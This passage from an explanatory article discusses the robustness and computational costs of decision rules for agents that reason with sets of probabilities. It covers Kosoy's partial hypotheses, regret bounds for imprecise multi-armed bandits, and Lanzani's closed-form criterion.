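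Another objection is that the sets can be wrong. If the robot believes that the gate is open at least 55% of the time and the true figure is 30%, it takes the short cut and averages $30 instead of the $55 or more it thought was guaranteed. If it allows for every figure from 0 to 100%, it never takes the short cut. Kosoy replies that an agent can hold many partial hypotheses and learn which are true without ever finding a complete description of the world. This is an advantage because a partial hypothesis can be true when every complete one is false. But at least one useful hypothesis must still be true, and the agent must be able to learn it. An agent can learn an unknown probability from experience if it stays fixed, but not if an opponent can change it every day.

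*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves some bounds on regret for this kind of learning, measuring regret against the payoff that the true set guarantees. In one special case, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Aryal and colleagues use a harder standard, comparing their agent with one that knows the true world, and the regret they report still grows in proportion to time.

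Lanzani's agent has a similar difficulty, because the alternatives it tests its models against must include the true distribution, although Lanzani reports that the two guarantees still hold when this condition is relaxed. The right value of c also depends on the problem, so the designer has to choose it.

Computation is another obstacle, because a set can contain infinitely many distributions. Aryal and colleagues store only the set's corners, since the lowest expected payoff always occurs at one of them and updating never creates new ones. This is easy with two arms, but if an agent knows only a range for each of 30 separate probabilities, the set has 2^30 corners, more than a billion. When the arms are independent, the agent can simply use the bottom of each range, but other problems may not allow this. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* leaves open the question of when an efficient algorithm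 with low regret exists. Kosoy told AXRP that a special logic for describing hypotheses might make the calculations easier, but had not proved that it would.

Lanzani's criterion is much cheaper to compute, because the minimum for each hypothesis has a simple formula:

−(1/λ) × log of the average of e^(−λ × payoff)

The agent can calculate this almost as easily as an expected payoff. Finding λ is harder, because the agent must search a wide range of alternatives for the one that best explains its data.
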